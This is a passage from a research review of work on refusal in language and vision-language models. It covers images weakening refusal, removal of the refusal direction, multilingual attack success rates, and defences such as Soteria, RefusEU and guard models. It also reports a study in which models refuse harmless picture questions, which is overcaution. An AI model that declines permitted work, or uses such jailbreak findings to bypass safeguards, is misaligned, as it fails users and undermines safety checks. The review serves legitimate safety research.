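Nandi and colleagues suggest why images might weaken refusal. They plotted each input's internal representation as a point in two dimensions, layer by layer. With text alone, harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters in the early layers of all three models. With images alone, toxic and harmless pictures separated only in late layers on LLaVA with Vicuna. They present this late separation as general, but MiniGPT4 separated the pictures from the first layer, and so did LLaVA with Mistral for most groups of memes. When an input contained both text and an image, the clusters merged after a few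 layers at most and stayed merged. They conclude that combining the two disrupts a model's ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

The plots don't support that conclusion, because only the picture's toxicity varies within each set. One set pairs harmless questions with either a harmless or a toxic picture, and the other does the same with harmful questions. The merged clusters therefore suggest that the model's representation no longer reflects whether the picture was toxic. To test whether a harmful question starts to look harmless to the model, the researchers would have to keep the picture fixed and change the question. They also made the combined plots only for LLaVA with Vicuna, and points that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the thousands of dimensions the model uses.

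Other researchers have tested the idea more directly, with conflicting results. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained simple classifiers to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using the internal representations of LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4. The classifiers were about 90% accurate when a caption replaced the image and about 65% accurate with the image itself, compared with about 50% for guessing. They concluded that images make harmful requests look safer to the model.

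Wei and colleagues object that such tests take the harmful intent out of the text and put it in the picture. The model may then fail to understand the picture, particularly when it has to convey something abstract like fraud. Wei and colleagues kept the text openly harmful, as Nandi and colleagues did. Their classifiers could distinguish harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks almost perfectly in the middle and late layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B. Many of the harmful replies also included warnings about risk or illegality. They infer that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

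Their harmless and harmful examples may also differ in subject and style, a weakness shared with *SABER*'s comparison of layers. That difference can't easily explain the warnings, though. For openly harmful requests, failure to refuse is a better explanation than failure to recognise harm, and it fits the evidence from text models that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate.

Li and colleagues' experiments on the models' internals also suggest that whether a model refuses depends largely on the text. They identified between 48 and 130 units in each model that contribute to refusing harmful text. Switching these off reduced refusal of openly harmful requests by 43 points on average, while switching off the few units they found using harmful images changed it by only about 1 point. When a harmful image came with an unrelated harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less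 than 26% of the time. If refusal depends mostly on the text, a model can stop registering that a picture is toxic and still recognize that the request is harmful.

### When caution overrides the picture

In a later paper on unnecessary refusals, *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models ordinary questions about pictures, then repeated them with an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. On one set of everyday photos, the share of questions declined rose from 0 to 32% on Qwen3-VL 8B, from 0 to 13% on LLaVA-1.6 with Vicuna and from 7% to 44% on Phi-3-Vision. They attribute this to safety alignment, but the instruction is about uncertainty and the questions are harmless, so the results are weak evidence of how models treat harmful requests.

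Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models can still get the answer from the picture when they decline to give it. Corrupting the picture changed the model's preference for the first word of its reply, even for questions it had declined. The picture therefore still influences the reply, but that doesn't prove the model can identify the answer, because the picture could also influence the decision to decline.

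As a stronger test, they then weakened the internal pattern associated with declining. On the everyday photos, Qwen3-VL's correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and its wrong ones from 5% to 10%, so it could apparently answer many of the questions it had declined. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, its correct answers rose by 27 points and its wrong ones by 30, which is about what guessing would produce. Phi-3-Vision did much better on POPE, with correct answers rising from 55% to 85% and wrong ones falling from 9% to 5%.

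## Has the group proposed ways to make models safer, in English or other languages?

LCS2 has trained models to write civil replies to hate speech, but it does not appear to have published a method for making models refuse harmful requests more reliably. Both of its jailbreak studies used English requests. Other groups developed the defences and produced the evidence on refusal in Hindi, Bengali and low-resource languages (those with little text for training models).

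### Training a model to answer hate speech

The group's closest work to safety alignment is CoARL, a method for generating counterspeech. *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how CoARL was used to train FLAN-T5, an open-weight Google model, in three stages.

In the first stage, the model learns to explain seven aspects of an offensive statement, including whom it targets, what the speaker intends and how readers might react. A one-line insult usually implies more than it states, and the researchers expected that a model would write a better reply if it could explain the implied stereotype.

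The second stage trains the model to write the replies, using 3,488 hateful statements with four replies each, or 13,952 examples in total. One reply is positive, one gives information, one asks a question and one denounces the statement. The researchers freeze the model's existing weights and train a small set of new ones, so that the model keeps what it learned in the first stage.

The third stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which classifiers replace the human judgements used in ordinary safety alignment. One classifier scores whether a reply supports the hateful statement (1) or opposes it (−1), another scores the quality of the argument from 0 to 1, and a third scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Suppose a reply scores −0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. Rescaled so that 1 is always best, the scores become (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8, 0.7 and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the reward is their average, 0.8. Training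 makes replies with high rewards more likely, with a penalty if the model drifts too far from its second-stage version. (The formula printed in the paper divides only the first score by three, which would give this reply 1.87. This is probably a misplaced bracket, since the text describes an average with a maximum of 1.)

The table shows automated measures of how well the replies matched the requested type, how good their arguments were and how toxic they were. The researchers compared CoARL with the earlier systems DialoGPT and QUARC.

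| System | Match with requested type | Argument quality | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QUARC | 0.745 | 0.790 | 0.108 |
| DialoGPT | 0.921 | 0.811 | 0.106 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, shown examples) | 0.891 | 0.914 | 0.043 |
| CoARL without the third stage | 0.946 | 0.815 | 0.101 |
| CoARL | 0.944 | 0.824 | 0.067 |

In the abstract, Hengle and colleagues report average improvements of about 3 points in matching the requested type and 4 in argument quality. CoARL's leads over DialoGPT are smaller, at 2.3 and 1.3 points. The third stage's main effect is to reduce toxicity by about a third. When the researchers left the toxicity classifier out of the reward, toxicity was 0.107, so the classifier seems to account for the whole reduction. ChatGPT's replies were still less toxic than CoARL's.

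The model was trained to score well on the qualities these measures cover, so human judgements are a useful check. Thirty-five evaluators with backgrounds in language processing or social science compared the replies. They found CoARL's arguments more effective than those of the version without the third stage 81% of the time, although the automated scores differ by less than a point. They also preferred its arguments to ChatGPT's 62% of the time, although ChatGPT scores 9 points higher on the automated measure. The automated measure is therefore a poor guide to what people find persuasive. The evaluators did not rate toxicity, so the only evidence of improvement there comes from a classifier.

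CoARL trains a model to reply to hateful statements, not to refuse requests. The model always has to write something back, and "I can't help with that" would score well on toxicity but badly as an argument. Low toxicity also isn't the same as safety, because a model could become very good at answering hateful statements and still write a polite scam email.

*Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) continues this line of work. It sorts hate speech into five categories, including stereotypes and conspiracy theories, and chooses a style of reply for each. Its dataset has 4,784 examples that link replies to evidence and reasoning. This could make counterspeech more accurate, but this paper, too, is about replies to hate speech rather than refusal.

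Neither jailbreak paper presents a defence. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their findings and write that preventing this requires human intervention. Nandi and colleagues plan to study prompts with several images. In later work on vision-language models that refuse too many harmless questions, the group weakened the internal pattern behind refusals, whereas a defence against jailbreaks would need to strengthen it.

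### The group's work in other languages

A limited search of the group's news and preprints found no LCS2 paper on how models refuse harmful requests in Hindi, Bengali, other low-resource languages or code-mixed text, which combines two languages in one message. The group's papers on hostile posts in Hindi and on multilingual hate speech are about detecting such content in what people write.

The group's other multilingual papers mostly measure ability. LCS2 announced in November 2025 that its EMNLP paper on the multilingual cultural literacy of language models had won an award. In January 2026 it announced that EACL, another language processing conference, had accepted a paper on reasoning over long multilingual texts. This is probably *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark that requires models to combine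 facts from different parts of a long text instead of just finding one. In multilingual settings, models made effective use of less than 30% of the text length they supposedly support.

According to the ACL Anthology's page *Tanmoy Chakraborty*, an earlier method, X-InSTA, chooses and arranges examples in one language to help a model with a task in another, and the group tested it on 44 language pairs. The word "alignment" in its full name does not refer to safety.

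A model's ability in a language affects how to interpret its safety tests, since a model that barely understands Bengali may fail to answer a harmful request without refusing it.

### Refusal in Indian languages

Most safety research still concerns English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, cite two reviews from 2025. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers and found a large gap between English and even widely spoken languages such as Chinese. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English.

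*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 6,000 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, gender, health and politics, translated into 12 Indic languages with a combined 1.2 billion-plus speakers. Agreement across languages was only 12.8%.

That number may overstate the problem. If agreement means that a prompt gets the same safety label in all 12 languages, even fairly consistent models will score badly. For example, if a model's reply in each language has an independent 84% chance of getting the usual label for that prompt, all 12 replies will get it only 0.84¹² ≈ 12% of the time. Low agreement also doesn't show whether the model is too permissive or too cautious in a given language, and some of the differences may come from translation. The results are still good evidence that a safety test in one language is a poor guide to how a model will handle a particular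 prompt in another. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that inconsistent refusals and ambiguous replies were especially common in the lower-resource languages.

In *Soteria* (2025), Banerjee, Layek and colleagues tested their defence of the same name on harmful requests in languages including English and four Indian languages, which allows a direct comparison. They used MultiJail, a public set of 315 harmful requests per language, and machine-translated the requests into languages the set lacked, including Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after they applied one version of the defence.

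| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 26 | 54 → 22 | 34 → 32 | 52 → 22 | 30 → 16 |
| Qwen2 7B | 35 → 25 | 37 → 20 | 14 → 11 | 47 → 34 | 30 → 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 → 12 | 27 → 18 | 20 → 2 | 10 → 4 | 5 → 2 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 21 → 4 | 35 → 20 | 16 → 15 | 26 → 22 | 23 → 21 |

Before the defence, three of the four models answered more harmful requests in Hindi than in English, but all four answered fewer in Bengali than in English. So models aren't always less safe in languages with less training text. Mistral's 5% rate in Telugu may not reflect safety, since a model that writes poor Telugu can't give much harmful help in it.

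### Soteria: changing the parts that handle a language

Soteria changes a model's weights without training it on refusals. The attention part of each layer consists of several units called *heads*. Banerjee and colleagues first look for the heads that matter most in a given language, using five simple tasks translated into that language, such as naming a country's capital. They give the model a few correct examples of a task and record each head's average output. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples, which makes the model do worse, and replace one head's output at a time with its recorded average. They select the heads that do most to bring back the correct answer.

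Next, they train a copy of the model on harmful questions and answers, and subtract the original weights from the copy's. The difference shows how the weights change when the model becomes more harmful, so they move the selected heads' output weights in the opposite direction. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.58 in the harmful copy, the safer model gets 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42, or a different value if the researchers scale the change up or down. The edit changes about 3% of the model's weights.

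The table above shows results for a version that changes the same set of heads for all languages. It cut the average success rate across the four models from 34% to 17% in English and from 38% to 20% in Hindi. The reductions were smaller in Bengali (21% to 15%) and Telugu (22% to 17%). General ability hardly changed, with Llama 3.1's MMLU score falling from 73 to 72.9.

The defence can also make a model less safe. On the researchers' own set of harmful requests, the same version raised the attack success rate on Phi-3.5 from 5% to 16% in Thai and from 12% to 18% in Telugu.

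Animesh Mukherjee, one of Soteria's developers, gave a more impressive figure in a talk, *Safety Alignment of LLMs* (Mukherjee, 2025). He said that language-specific steering cut attack success from about 60% to about 10% across several languages. He didn't name Soteria, but his description matches it. The paper doesn't support that figure as a typical result. In its tables, no starting rate for plain harmful requests is above 54%. Yet according to its text, MultiJail rates for low-resource languages often start above 60% and rarely end below 40%. That passage describes the version with separate heads for each language, which could explain why the final rates differ from those in the tables, but not why the starting rates do, since the unmodified models are the same.

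Banerjee and colleagues also tested two jailbreaks on Llama 3.1, including Arditi and colleagues' removal of the refusal direction. Soteria reduced that attack's success rate on MultiJail's low-resource languages from 61% to 36%. This is useful protection, but an attacker can use the original Llama 3.1 instead.

### RefusEU: training on refusals in several languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages that pairs each harmful question with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used these pairs for direct preference optimization, with the refusal as the preferred reply.

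The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, to make the effect of the new training easier to see. The table shows attack success rates in percent on 1,400 new harmful questions per language. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The researchers class Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

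| Version | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama 3.1 | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Refusal removed | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Trained in English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Trained in the six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Trained in all but English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Trained in all 12 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

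Training in all 12 languages worked best for the 70B model, but on the 8B model it led to the highest average attack success rate of the four training sets, at 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English alone. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that it worked best for both models. Their broader conclusion that English training is not enough also depends on the 70B model, which still answered 19.8% of harmful questions in Slovenian after training in English alone.

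Even for the 70B model, the advantage may come from having more data rather than from the variety of languages. The full training set has 34,668 examples and the English one has 2,889. Training on 34,668 English examples would show how much the extra data helps.

English-only training made the 8B model much less likely to reply in the user's language, which the success rate also doesn't measure. The drops were nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovak speaker who gets a refusal in English may not understand why the model declined.

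Harmful requests have much lower success rates with RefusEU than with Soteria, but the results aren't directly comparable. RefusEU's test questions come from the same process as its training questions, with the same categories of crime and styles of writing, whereas Soteria was tested on requests from other datasets. On two outside benchmarks of toxic text, RefusEU training cut the rate from about 20% to below 5%. RefusEU covers no Indian languages, and extending it to Hindi or Tamil would require thousands of new examples in each. Soteria needs only a few simple translated tasks per language, so it is easier to extend, but models using it seem to answer more harmful requests.

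Another option is to leave the model unchanged and put a guard model in front of it. *IndicGuard* (2026) provides one for Indic languages. It blocked none of the harmless but sensitive prompts in XSTest, a standard test of excessive caution. *BanglaShield* (2026) covers Bengali in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with other languages. A guard could also translate requests into English before classifying them. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), one study found that this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages, though translation can lose the harmful intent. Guards are better suited to models that companies host themselves, since anyone running an open-weight model can leave the guard out.

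### Is the problem recognising harm or refusing?

A model that answers a harmful request in Tamil may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it but not refused. Better processing of Tamil would help in the first case, while the second requires a stronger link between detecting harm and refusing.

In the RefusEU results, the 8B model answered 6% of harmful questions in Latvian after training on English refusals alone, down from 54%. This suggests that it could already recognise much of the harm in Latvian. But the training set contained no harmless questions, so the model may instead have learned to refuse too much. Its unchanged score on a multilingual version of MMLU is only weak evidence against over-refusal, because a multiple-choice exam gives a model little reason to refuse.

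*Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the 2026 study of a multilingual model, gives some support to the other explanation. The gap along the harm direction between the requests the model answered and those it refused suggests that it registered less harm in the ones it answered, if both groups were equally harmful.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) is the closest multilingual counterpart to LCS2's work on model internals. The researchers translated English prompts into 13 other languages and computed a refusal direction in each from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They concluded that safety-aligned languages share the direction. But before computing it, they dropped the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. Their directions therefore describe refusals that work, and are less informative about why refusal fails in a language where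 the model often answers harmful requests. None of the languages belongs to the Dravidian family, which includes Tamil and Telugu.

That study tests a direction, not LCS2's claim that safety mechanisms are concentrated in the middle-to-late layers. The limited search found no study that repeats Joshi and colleagues' comparison of layers using an Indian language. Soteria's results give a reason to try it, because the most important attention heads in Llama 3.1 were in the middle layers for English and Hindi but in the last few for Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Banerjee and colleagues found these heads with tasks like naming capitals, so they may have little to do with refusal. But if the model does process Bengali in later layers than English, harmful and harmless requests in Bengali may also diverge at a different depth.
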